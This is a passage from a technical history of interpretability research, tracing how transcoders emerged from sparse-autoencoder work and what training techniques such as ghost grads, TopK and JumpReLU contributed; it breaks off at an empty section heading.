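The 79% figure for the share of the MLP layer's benefit that survives reconstruction was also less impressive than it sounds. Bricken and colleagues considered it an overestimate because it compares the autoencoder with a model whose MLP layer has been deleted, and a model may do unusually badly without a layer it trained with. They added that in informal experiments they reached similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

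Splitting went much further than the three base64 features. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. The researchers had not expected this. They considered whether the L1 penalty was responsible, since a single feature for "the" in physics is sparser than one feature for "the" and another for physics. They thought it more likely that the model itself made the distinction, at least in part. If it represented the word and the subject separately, it could only add a prediction of tokens that follow "the" to a prediction of tokens common in physics, while a combined feature allows a more precise prediction.

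Bricken and colleagues also described something close to what Chanin and colleagues named absorption a year later. The Arabic feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues found such gaps in other features and treated them as a result of splitting rather than a separate fault.

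Finally, the Arabic feature was spread over many neurons, 27 of them with weights of magnitude 0.1 or more. In a comment alongside the paper, Neel Nanda reported that 92% of features were dense combinations of neurons. So there were several reasons to be dissatisfied with autoencoders in October 2023.

### Features as changes to the output

One reader of the paper asked why the autoencoder should reconstruct neuron activations. An MLP layer affects the rest of the network only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so information in the activations that doesn't reach this vector has no effect on what the model does.

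In this model, the output matrix turns 512 activations into 128 numbers, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of activation space don't affect the layer's output. An autoencoder trained on the activations has to reproduce those dimensions along with the ones that matter. The reader suggested that it would be more natural to decompose the layer's output or the residual stream after the layer.

The comment also interpreted the features differently. Bricken and colleagues mostly described a feature by the text on which it fires, although they noted that every feature in a one-layer model is also an action that makes certain next tokens more likely. The reader considered the action more fundamental. It is odd for a small model to have a detector for "the" in writing about materials science, but much less odd for it to have a direction that raises the probability of "magnetic", "coupling", "electron"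 and "scattering" and fires on text where those words tend to come next.

If this is right, the features' effects on the output are weaker confirmation than the researchers supposed. In the last layer, the scores are close to a fixed linear function of the activations, so an autoencoder that learns to copy the activations indirectly learns about the scores. The independence that seemed to favour autoencoders over transcoders was partly an artefact of the one-layer setting.

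The reader acknowledged that this view couldn't hold throughout a deep network, where earlier layers also act through later ones. The proposal was still for an autoencoder and didn't include a sparse network that predicts the output from the input. But it did identify the output that a transcoder should match. The reader reached this idea by considering what an MLP layer does, and the argument didn't depend on dead features, splitting or poor reconstruction.

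### MLP stretchers

Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea of the transcoder to two earlier proposals, which they describe as "proposed, but not explored". One appeared in December 2023 under the name "MLP stretchers". Max Li, who suggested the idea to two researchers outside Anthropic, seems to have invented it. The researchers had been training autoencoders for every MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers, and were releasing the dictionaries and the training code.

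Li started from the idea that a feature is a neuron in a sufficiently large model, which is close to the definition Elhage and colleagues had preferred in September 2022. If so, one way to find the features of an MLP layer is to train a larger version of the layer. The researchers gave the example of a layer with 512 inputs, 1,024 neurons and 512 outputs. The stretcher takes the same input $x$, has 16,384 hidden units, and learns to produce $\text{MLP}(x)$ while using few of them. It is essentially a transcoder under another name, and the reasoning behind it is almost the same as the argument that could have been made in 2022 from superposition and distillation.

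The experiment needed very little new work. These researchers trained their ordinary autoencoders on the output of the MLP layer, whereas Anthropic trained on its neurons. A stretcher has the same target and the same sparse hidden layer, so they only had to feed it the layer's input instead. They included it in their code as an experimental option, alongside an entropy-based replacement for the L1 penalty. The replacement failed, with features either never firing or firing on nearly every token.

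They thought the dictionaries from the stretchers were decent but decided not to pursue the idea further. They published no measurements of these dictionaries and gave no reason for stopping. They had trained the autoencoders for another project and considered them good enough to start on it, so they had little reason to develop a second kind of dictionary that looked about as good.

They also clearly knew about the problems with autoencoders. In their set of dictionaries with 8,192 features, the average number of features active per token reached 235 in the last layer, far more than a person can follow. In the larger set, with 32,768 features and a heavier penalty, 77% to 88% of the features were dead, depending on the layer. They discussed these problems at some length but didn't present stretchers as a solution, and a stretcher with the same penalty would have had no obvious protection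 against either.

### Predicting future activations

The other proposal came from Anthropic in January 2024, in a note of a few paragraphs by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah, who had all worked on the October paper. The note proposed training the sparse network to take in activations from one point in the model and predict those at a later point, so that it would approximate part of the model's computation and not just its state.

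The group was trying three versions:

1. From the inputs to the MLP layer's neurons, predict the neurons' activations after the nonlinear function.
2. From the residual stream before the MLP layer, predict the layer's output. This is the standard transcoder.
3. From the residual stream before the attention layer, predict that layer's output, using a wide attention block with some penalty to keep it sparse.

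Work on the attention version had barely begun, and the researchers weren't sure how to make it sparse. Both MLP versions produced interpretable features, but the researchers couldn't yet say with confidence whether these were better or worse than an autoencoder's. Anthropic asked readers to treat all the notes in the collection like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, and this note had no figures.

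The advantage it named was that circuit analysis becomes much easier. To see why, compare how each device computes its features from the residual stream $x$. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ be the weights and biases that feed the model's own neurons, and let $\sigma$ be their nonlinear function. Leaving out the normalisation step that most models apply first, an autoencoder on the neurons computes

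$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e\,(\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The model's nonlinear function stands between the stream and the feature. The version that starts from the inputs to the neurons computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(U\,(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + c\big)$$

Here everything inside the ReLU is linear in $x$, as it is in the standard transcoder. The only nonlinear step left is the feature's own, and a researcher who has identified the feature doesn't need to look behind it. The output side is linear too. In the version that predicts the neurons' activations, each feature's direction passes through the MLP layer's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ on its way to the stream. The direct connection from feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later one is then

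$$u_j^{\top}\, W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\, W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}\, v_i$$

where $u_j$ contains the input weights of the later feature and $v_i$ is the output direction of the earlier one. In the standard transcoder the two matrices drop out, which leaves $u_j^{\top} v_i$.

The note presented this as an extension of the linear analysis in Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework, which could not continue through MLP neurons. Olah had drafted the 2021 paper, so it isn't surprising that someone in this group saw the connection.

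### Why transcoders appeared when they did

Li's idea applied a definition from 2022, and Anthropic's note returned to a problem from 2021. Neither proposal cited disappointing experience with autoencoders as its reason. "Easier" circuit analysis implies a comparison with autoencoders, but their disadvantage follows from where they sit in the model. The formula for an autoencoder on the neurons already has the nonlinear function in the middle, so the disadvantage could be seen without training one.

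This evidence covers only stated reasons, and people seldom explain their reasons fully in short notes. The four researchers who wrote Anthropic's note knew the October paper thoroughly, and Nanda's result on dense features had appeared alongside it. They may have had that result in mind without mentioning it. If so, it would have made an old concern more precise, because the group had already warned in 2022 that learned features would be "virtual neurons" separate from the model's real ones.

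The dates suggest that the success of sparse autoencoders mattered more to the first transcoder proposals than their failures did. Everything needed to think of a transcoder had existed for a year before October 2023, but no proposal from that year seems to have survived. Two then appeared within about three months of the first convincing dictionary. By then people knew that a large sparse dictionary for a language model could be readable, and they had code for training one. For both groups, a transcoder was a small change to a program they were already running. The timing may also reflect that far more people were working on dictionaries after October 2023, which made any variation on them likely to appear sooner.

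Both groups had the idea early, but neither concentrated on it. Anthropic was working on larger autoencoders, and by January had trained them on an eight-layer model and on models with billions of parameters. The tests used at the time measured how readable individual features were, and transcoders had no clear advantage on them. Their benefit would appear only when somebody followed a computation from one layer to the next, and neither group published an example of that with its proposal. Dunefsky and colleagues took up the problem later in 2024, after a conversation with Batson.

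## Tracing features through MLP layers, and the first full transcoder study, December 2023 to June 2024

By the end of 2023, researchers could list the features on either side of an MLP layer in a small language model, but they couldn't show how the layer turned one set into the other. Two attempts to do this with autoencoder features that winter ran into trouble. Three of the four people behind one of those attempts then carried out the first full study of transcoders. Of all the work on transcoders, this study is the most likely to have been motivated by a failure of autoencoders.

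### Learning the connections from data

Logan Riggs, one of the researchers behind the September 2023 paper by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, looked for the connections in the same way as the features, by training. Riggs used Pythia-70M, the small open model with six layers, with one autoencoder on the input of each MLP layer and another on its output. If $F_1$ holds the feature activations before the layer and $F_2$ those after it, the simplest connection between them is a matrix:

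$$F_2 \approx W F_1$$

An L1 penalty on the entries of $W$ pushes most of them to zero, so each later feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

Although an MLP layer isn't linear, Riggs found that a matrix predicted most later features almost as well as a small network with a hidden layer of its own. The share was 78% in layer 1 and between 96% and 99.1% in layers 2 to 5, though the cut-off for "almost as well" was fairly arbitrary. Some of the connections were easy to read. One feature in layer 1 was roughly 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young", and it fired on those three words. Another fired on "said" only where no quotation came before it. Its formula was 0.68 times a general feature for "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for "said" after a quotation.

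Riggs acknowledged that these connections are correlational. A matrix can predict a later feature from an earlier one because both activate on the same text, even if the MLP layer doesn't use the earlier feature to compute the later one.

Riggs turned to the network with a hidden layer for the features that the matrix predicted worst. About 80% of its hidden units in layer 1 seemed to have a single meaning, but those in layer 3 made no sense. Riggs then added a sparsity penalty to the hidden layer, which left about 25 of its roughly 3,000 units active at a time, but the units were not much easier to interpret.

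This sparse network is close to a transcoder, because it maps activity before an MLP layer to activity after it through a sparse hidden layer. But its inputs and outputs are autoencoder features, whereas a transcoder reads and writes the model's own vectors. Riggs already had the autoencoder features and wanted to connect them. Someone who had never trained an autoencoder would have had only the model's vectors, and in this one respect would have started closer to a transcoder.

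### Treating the layer as linear

The other attempt was a two-week sprint by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at MATS, a programme in which established researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety. Nanda had found in October 2023 that most autoencoder features are dense combinations of neurons, and suggested the project. The team wanted to trace such a feature back through an MLP layer without understanding thousands of neurons at once.

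Their answer was to use the gradient. Let $w$ be the encoder direction of a feature that reads the layer's output. The feature's response, before its own ReLU, depends on $w^{\top}\text{MLP}(x)$. Near a particular input $x_0$, a linear function approximates this quantity:

$$n(x_0) = \nabla_x \left[ w^{\top}\, \text{MLP}(x) \right]_{x = x_0}, \qquad w^{\top}\,\text{MLP}(x) \approx n(x_0)^{\top} x + \text{constant}$$

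The vector $n$ represents the feature at the layer's input, so the researchers could analyze it with the linear tools of the 2021 framework. For example, they could multiply $n$ by the model's token vectors to see which tokens directly activate the feature, a technique they called de-embedding.

The researchers tried the method on five features in models of one and two layers, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. It worked well on a feature that seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. De-embedding also gave a high score to an unrelated Hindi character. When they put this character in a prompt, the feature fired on it, though less strongly. The usual check, looking at the text on which a feature fires most, had not revealed this.

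In the two-layer model, the researchers also expressed a feature from the second MLP layer in terms of features from the first, hoping that a handful would stand out. Instead, 512 features, about 3% of the dictionary, had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. A bell curve with no outliers would have about 2% that far out in one tail, or 5% in both. The researchers concluded that either the model's connections weren't sparse or the autoencoders failed to find the sparse ones.

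The method also underestimated the effect of attention on a feature that fires at the end of words such as "doesn't" and "won't". On one example, the linear analysis gave the attention heads a total contribution of only 0.34, excluding the marker at the start of the text, so attention looked unimportant. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with the output from a prompt on which the feature did not fire, the feature's activation changed by 1.12.

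The accuracy of the approximation depended on where they took the gradient. For the feature in the two-layer model, they computed the gradient at 48 examples and compared the directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.70 among the 24 examples on which the feature responded most, 0.31 among the other 24, and 0.11 between the two groups. The gradient therefore described the feature fairly well where it already fired, but was a poor guide to what would activate it elsewhere.

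### Why the connections change with the input

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that one neuron reads $x_1 + x_2$, the other reads $x_1 - x_2$, and a later feature adds up their outputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input $(1, 0.5)$, both neurons are on. The two $x_2$ terms cancel and $f = 2x_1 = 2$, so the gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. At $(1, 2)$, the neuron with input $x_1 - x_2$ receives $-1$ and is off, so $f = x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and the gradient is 1 for each input. The connection from $x_1$ to the feature has halved, although the weights are the same.

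The example also shows how a linear analysis can miss the effect of attention. Suppose $x_2$ is the contribution of an attention head. At $(1, 0.5)$, the feature's gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero, so the head appears not to matter. But raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 2 raises the feature from 2 to 3. The four researchers suggested that a nonlinear effect of this kind might explain their mistake about "doesn't". A real layer has thousands of neurons, and each pattern of active and inactive neurons can have its own gradient.

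The difficulty disappears if the two neurons are themselves readable, because a researcher can then stop at each neuron instead of jumping over both. The connections into one neuron are always 1 and 1, and those into the other are always 1 and −1. The input determines only which neurons are on. Elhage and colleagues described this procedure in 2021. Autoencoder features cause trouble because they lie on either side of the neurons, so every connection between them passes through units that nobody can read.

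### Connections with a fixed part

In Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, a post of 30 April, the team replaced those units. The full paper by Dunefsky and colleagues followed in June. Their transcoder is the wide, sparse student that somebody could have derived from superposition and distillation in 2022, trained with the same loss. For an input $x$ to the MLP layer, its feature activations are

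$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The connection between two transcoder features follows in a few lines. Take feature $i$ in layer $l$ and feature $j$ in a later layer $m$, at the same token. Let $d_i$ be the direction in which feature $i$ writes, which is a column of its decoder, and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ reads, which is a row of its encoder. Before its ReLU, feature $j$ has the value

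$$e_j^{\top} x^{(m)} + b_j$$

The stream $x^{(m)}$ is a sum, and one of its terms is the output of the MLP layer in layer $l$. The transcoder's copy of that output, with a constant bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, is

$$\text{MLP}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}) \approx \sum_i z_i(x^{(l)})\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Multiplying each term by $e_j$ gives the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$:

$$\underbrace{z_i(x^{(l)})}_{\text{depends on the input}} \;\times\; \underbrace{d_i^{\top} e_j}_{\text{fixed}}$$

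Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation $z_i$ the input-dependent part and the dot product the input-invariant part. The activation is zero for most features on any given token, so only a few connections are active on that token. The dot product is the same for every text because it comes from the transcoders' weights. The derivation doesn't use the MLP's gradient, and its only approximation is replacing the MLP layer with the transcoder.

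If the path runs through attention head $h$, from position $s$ to position $t$, the contribution is

$$z_i(x_s^{(l)}) \; A^h_{ts} \; e_j^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, d_i$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention share from the actual run, held constant as in the 2021 framework. The researchers also treat the normalisation step before each layer as multiplication by a constant. The full connection therefore depends on the prompt through the attention shares and the normalisation as well as through the activation.

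A large dot product shows that an earlier feature would strongly excite a later one if it fired, but it may rarely fire when the later one matters. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the earlier features by this fixed dot product alone, and then by their average actual contribution over a dataset. For one feature in layer 5, the two rankings shared six of their top ten features and 22 of their top 50. For one in layer 8, they shared only three of the top ten and seven of the top 50. The fixed weights are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but a researcher still needs data to find out which connections the model uses.

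Sparsity also limits how well a network can imitate a dense one. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) explains this in terms of rank, the number of independent directions in which a linear map can vary its output. For each pattern of active neurons, a ReLU layer acts as a linear map of fairly high rank. A transcoder with 50 active features can vary its output in at most 50 independent directions until another feature switches on.

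### How transcoders compared with autoencoders

In the June paper, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared them with autoencoders. Because sparsity reduces accuracy, they varied the sparsity penalty and plotted the damage to the model's predictions against L0 for both methods. Transcoders did about as well as autoencoders or better.

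They cautioned that this result might depend on tuning. A learning rate that suits autoencoders may not suit transcoders, so a gap between their curves may reflect the settings more than the methods. The comparison in the April post was small, with eight autoencoders and eight transcoders, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small at the same learning rate. Layer 8 is also an easy test, because GPT-2 small loses little performance when a constant average replaces the output of one of its MLP layers. Its training may have encouraged backups by randomly switching off parts of the network.

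The researchers also judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for the autoencoder. A difference of three could easily come from chance in samples this small, so the result supports only the claim that the two are equally interpretable. An informal survey in April also found recognisable patterns in 29 of the first 30 features in a layer-8 transcoder that fired more than once in 10,000 tokens. Five of these fired on a single token, four on the forms of a single verb, and the other 20 on something more complex. The survey used only the text on which each feature fired most strongly, which tends to make features seem easier to interpret than they are.

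A circuit usually runs through several layers, so the errors of several transcoders add up. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders, the model's average cross-entropy loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 2.8% to 1.5%. Keeping the original first and last MLP layers, which the transcoders copied worst, brought the loss down to 4.06. The team called this decent fidelity. Losing almost half the probability of the correct token is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust a long path through the model.

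The team described the benefit of transcoders as circuit analysis through the MLP layer, which addresses only one of the known faults of autoencoders, dense features. Transcoders were about as interpretable and as inaccurate as autoencoders, and training them required activations from both sides of the layer. None of this suggests that researchers turned to transcoders to fix the general quality of autoencoders.

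### Working out a feature from its connections

To test this benefit, the researchers tried to work out what a feature does without looking at any text on which it fires. In these blind case studies, they could see the links between features on a prompt and the tokens that a feature's weights favour in general, but not the tokens in the prompt.

One study traced feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small backwards from token 37 of a prompt, where it fired strongly. The team used a greedy search from earlier work by Dunefsky and Cohan. The search scores all earlier features at all positions by their contributions and keeps the largest few. It then repeats the process from each of these, discards the weaker paths, and merges the rest into a graph. Error nodes account for whatever the paths leave out. The team took this idea from Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had used it in graphs of autoencoder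 features.

The clues came from five features and four positions:

- At token 37 itself, two features in layer 0 contributed, and their weights favoured semicolons.
- At token 36, the contribution came through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967.
- At token 35, it came through a feature in layer 6 whose largest fixed connections were from two layer-0 features, one for Polish surnames and one for English surnames.
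- At token 31, it came through a feature for opening brackets.

The team guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations, because a bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon together suggested one. The text on which the feature fires most strongly confirmed the guess. Examples where it fires more weakly included semicolons in other kinds of brackets, which the team had not predicted.

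The fixed part, which comes from the weights, showed that the surname feature had connections from both Polish and English surnames before anyone tried a second sentence.

One reader of the post questioned how blind the studies were. Layer-0 features are so close to single tokens that listing those active at the last ten positions would nearly reveal the text, and somebody could then guess the feature without tracing anything. The objection is fair, because the citation study relied heavily on layer-0 features, though identifying which positions mattered also required the connections. The team also published a failed blind study of a feature that fires in economic statistics.

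In the June paper, Dunefsky and colleagues also used transcoder features to re-examine the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which other researchers had already studied, and reported new findings about it. After a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model assigns higher probability to two-digit endings above 37. This work usefully complemented the blind studies because the team had not chosen the behaviour from among its own features.

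### A second group builds the same graphs

In May 2024, between the post and the paper, a group at Fudan University published almost the same method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small and transcoders on its MLP layers, with 24,576 features in each. They also noticed that part of the connection between two features never changes, and called this edge invariance.

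They also addressed why a transcoder should allow circuit analysis when a simple MLP layer blocks it, since both contain a ReLU. They argued that sparsity makes the transcoder's hidden units interpretable, so a researcher doesn't need to break them down further.

Their graph has one node for each active feature. With attention held fixed, the value of node $u$ is

$$a_u = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v\Big)$$

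where $k_{v,u}$ is the weight of the edge from $v$ to $u$. Some nodes have no edges leading into them: the features of the tokens themselves, the position of each token, and the reconstruction errors. Ge and colleagues proved that the value of the output node equals the sum of the contributions from these starting nodes. A researcher can therefore calculate how much of an output a smaller graph explains without running the model again.

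To make the graph smaller, they calculate contributions backwards from the output and stop at any node whose contribution falls below a threshold. The contributions of earlier nodes therefore don't include effects that pass through excluded nodes. On 20 test prompts, this preserved more of the output at each graph size than the usual method, which calculates all contributions before removing weak nodes.

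GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and does the same if the first two names change places. Earlier work on attention heads had attributed both completions to one circuit. Ge and colleagues found that the two cases use the same attention heads but different features. When "Mary" comes second, the model identifies it as a name that follows "and". When "Mary" comes first, the model relies on a feature for the main subject of the text. Ge and colleagues interpreted the features by hand and called their account of the two circuits non-rigorous, so it is plausible rather than established.

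This group had also started by trying to trace autoencoder features through an MLP layer. A February 2024 paper by several of the same researchers, on a model that plays the board game Othello, made the layer linear by fixing which neurons were on. Both teams therefore tried a linear approximation with autoencoders, then moved to transcoders within a few months. This is good evidence that the dense features of autoencoders gave people a reason to use transcoders. It is less clear that the two teams arrived at transcoders independently.

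### Separate discoveries or shared influence

People who borrow a device usually borrow its name too. Dunefsky and colleagues had heard the word "transcoder" by word of mouth at MATS and did not know who coined it. Ge and colleagues used the same word in a paper that cites neither the April post nor Anthropic's January note. They also wrote that transcoders allow for "predicting future activations", which is the title of that note. It is very unlikely that they came up with both independently. But they still call the device a "Skip SAE" in their appendix, which looks like their own earlier name for it, so they may have built it before adopting the common name.

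Dunefsky and colleagues credit the two earlier proposals and thank Batson, who had helped write the January note, for the discussion that prompted them to look into transcoders. The April post credits Nanda with the idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features.

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, commented under the April post that a group had been planning to train "sparse MLPs like this" that week. The group was already thinking about wider, sparser attention layers, and about training several layers together to make the connections between them sparse too. Dunefsky describes trying something similar in *All of Jacob Dunefsky's Comments + Replies*. Dunefsky had trained a transcoder with an extra penalty on its connections to autoencoder features, but many of its features had several meanings, and the connections looked strange.

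Lee Sharkey, who had helped run the first autoencoder trial in 2022, described another source of interest in transcoders. Sharkey and two colleagues had just published a version for attention layers. Sharkey said people had already used the word "transcoder" for a similar but substantially different device. "Lucius", presumably Bushnaq, had pointed out problems with that device, and the wish to solve them had helped create interest in the present kind. A failure was therefore part of the motive in this case, but Sharkey attributed it to the earlier device, not to autoencoders.

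The reasoning most independent of sparse autoencoder work is in *Sparse MLP Distillation*, an undated report that never uses the word "transcoder". Its author wanted to "refactor" an MLP layer by training a wider, sparser student to copy it, reasoning that two networks with the same inputs and outputs probably use the same features. A similar argument from distillation was available in 2022. The author also objected in principle to autoencoders, because they might learn features of the activations that have nothing to do with what the layer computes. Even so, much of the code came from Nanda's work on autoencoders.

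The author tried the idea on a two-layer model trained on children's stories and judged it worse than an autoencoder. About 29% of the student's neurons were copies of the layer's original neurons and just as hard to interpret. The student's other neurons averaged 2.8 on a 0-to-4 scale for having a single meaning, compared with 3.2 for the autoencoder's features. Even with the lightest penalty, the student's reconstruction error was 3.30, against 1.08 for an autoencoder of the same width. Heavier penalties raised the error and left more neurons dead, so the author concluded that increasing the penalty would not help.

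Noa Nabeshima, who had already trained similar networks with 20,000 neurons on a four-layer story model, disagreed, saying the author probably did need a heavier penalty. In Nabeshima's networks, the copied neurons almost disappeared at the heaviest setting, and nearly all the neurons that still fired seemed interpretable. Across the four layers, the networks kept between 81% and 96% of the original MLP layers' benefit, compared with 79% for the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, though the models were too different for a strict comparison. The author measured accuracy by how closely the student copied the layer's output, while Nabeshima measured how well the model still predicted text. Neither tested whether the student made a computation easier to trace, which is the advantage of transcoders. The success of autoencoders counted against transcoders in this case because it gave the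 author an alternative that looked better.

At least seven individuals or groups, counting Anthropic and the MLP-stretcher researchers, had therefore trained a transcoder or were about to. They used various names for it, which suggests that several thought of it on their own. But they were hardly independent of autoencoders, since most had used them or borrowed code written for them, and all worked in a field that had mostly been discussing autoencoders since October 2023. The idea evidently came easily to people with that background, but this is much weaker evidence about people without it.

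### What the failed attempts contributed

The April post states that something beyond autoencoders is necessary because they do not show how a model computes an activation, and because methods that estimate one feature's effect on another depend on the inputs used. The researchers had spent part of the winter discovering these problems themselves. No earlier proposal for transcoders is as directly linked to disappointing results.

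The four researchers got the idea of the transcoder from other people, not from this failure alone. Those people's published reasons for it were a definition of features from 2022 and a circuit problem from 2021. At the end of the sprint, the four researchers' own ideas for further work still used autoencoders. They planned to spend the rest of the programme exploring the gradient method further, and they suggested training autoencoders at different layers together to make the dense connections between their features sparser.

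Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's bad experience with autoencoders probably mattered more for what they did with the idea. They had just struggled to trace a feature through an MLP layer, so they tested transcoders on that task, where transcoders had a large advantage. The MLP-stretcher researchers had earlier judged their dictionaries decent and moved on, and *Sparse MLP Distillation* had found autoencoders better on readability and reconstruction error.

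That experience also took little work to gain. The sprint lasted two weeks and used models with one and two layers. The difficulty it exposed follows from the position of the neurons and can be worked out on paper with just two neurons. But the sprint relied on existing dictionaries, including one Nanda had trained, and on the knowledge that their features were worth tracing.

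## What autoencoder research learned in 2024, and what transcoder training took from it

Dunefsky and colleagues trained the first carefully tested transcoders, which were small, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each run took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU. Nine months later, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In between, several companies learned to train very large sparse autoencoders. If transcoders depended on autoencoders for technique, the evidence should be in the work from those months.

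### Keeping features alive

Resampling, the October 2023 procedure for repairing dead features, became less effective as dictionaries grew. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could easily be dead despite resampling. Dead features are hard to revive because they receive no gradient. When a feature's ReLU outputs zero on every input, a small change to its weights leaves the output at zero, so ordinary training doesn't update them.

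Anthropic's replacement, ghost grads, added a term to the loss to supply the missing gradient. At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. Run the autoencoder normally and compute the residual, the part of the input that it failed to reproduce.
2. Run it again using only the features that have not fired for two million tokens, with an exponential function in place of their ReLU.
3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of the residual.
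4. Measure the squared error between the two, rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The exponential is always positive and increasing, so every dead feature gets a gradient that pushes it towards whatever the live features leave unexplained. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but it left few dead features and often none.

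Confidence in ghost grads lasted only a few weeks. In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggested that Anthropic did not understand why the method worked. Early experiments on larger models also showed little benefit from ghost grads. Anthropic revised its view in March, and by April it used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because a new training setup left less than 1% of features dead.

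In another February note, Anthropic explained how features die. Nanda had noticed that the encoder directions of the almost-dead features were nearly identical, even across different random initializations. Anthropic traced this to the L1 penalty. If a feature fires before it has found a useful direction, it adds to the penalty without reducing the reconstruction error, so training pushes its weights towards zero. The exceptions are its weights on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text. After the autoencoder subtracts a fixed bias from its input, these neurons have nearly constant values, which also help keep the feature off if the weights have the right sign.

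The April setup gave features a better start. The sparsity penalty began at zero and rose to full strength over the first 5% of training, and the encoder began as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially read and wrote the same direction. A short calculation suggests why this helps. If $w$ is a direction of length one and the feature responds with $w^{\top}x > 0$, adding the feature to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error from $\lVert x \rVert^2$ to

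$$\lVert x - (w^{\top}x)\,w \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - (w^{\top}x)^2$$

The feature is therefore useful from the first step, whichever direction it happens to start with.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI arrived at the same starting weights at about the same time. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they found that up to 90% of latents died without precautions, and noted that only 12 million of the 34 million features in an Anthropic autoencoder were alive. They combined the transposed start with an auxiliary loss. Like ghost grads, this loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, but it uses only a fixed number at a time, those with the largest responses. Their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, ended up with only 7% of its latents dead.

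### Activations that come out too small

The L1 penalty also makes the surviving features too weak. Suppose a single feature of length one is present at strength $a$. The autoencoder's activation $f$ then minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

as long as the result is positive. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature present at strength 1 comes out at 0.8, and a feature at strength 0.2 or below disappears. Statisticians had known about this shrinkage since Robert Tibshirani's work on L1 penalties in 1996.

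Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by holding fixed which latents were active on each input and searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. For autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the best values were higher on average than the actual ones. Using these values instead closed only part of the gap to autoencoders trained without the penalty, so L1 had other problems besides shrinkage.

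Researchers proposed several remedies in 2024. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey left the original training alone and afterwards adjusted a scaling factor for each feature. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced gated autoencoders, which decide whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it fires. They then turned to the JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

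The threshold can remove weak responses without shrinking strong ones. But the output jumps at the threshold, so the true gradient gives no information about where to put $\theta$, and training has to use an approximate gradient.

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK function keeps the $k$ largest responses on each token and sets the rest to zero, which leaves squared error as the main loss. Researchers can then choose L0 directly instead of guessing which $\lambda$ will produce it. TopK gave better reconstructions than the ordinary ReLU at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with the number of latents. But TopK makes a simple token use as many features as a complicated one.

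TopK and JumpReLU both came from work outside language modeling and were available to anyone training a transcoder in 2022. Gao and colleagues trace TopK autoencoders to a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, and the name JumpReLU to a 2019 paper on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks.

Anthropic tried changing the shape of the penalty instead. In February 2024, its researchers replaced L1 with

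$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

which has slope $A$ when $f$ is zero and almost no slope when $f$ is large. It therefore discourages marginal activations as L1 does, but hardly shrinks strong ones. These autoencoders did better on both sparsity and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, yet their features were much harder to interpret. Many fired far too often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and no adjustment fixed this. Anthropic put the idea aside as no longer promising. Anyone judging by the standard measurements alone would have adopted it.

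### Choosing a size in advance

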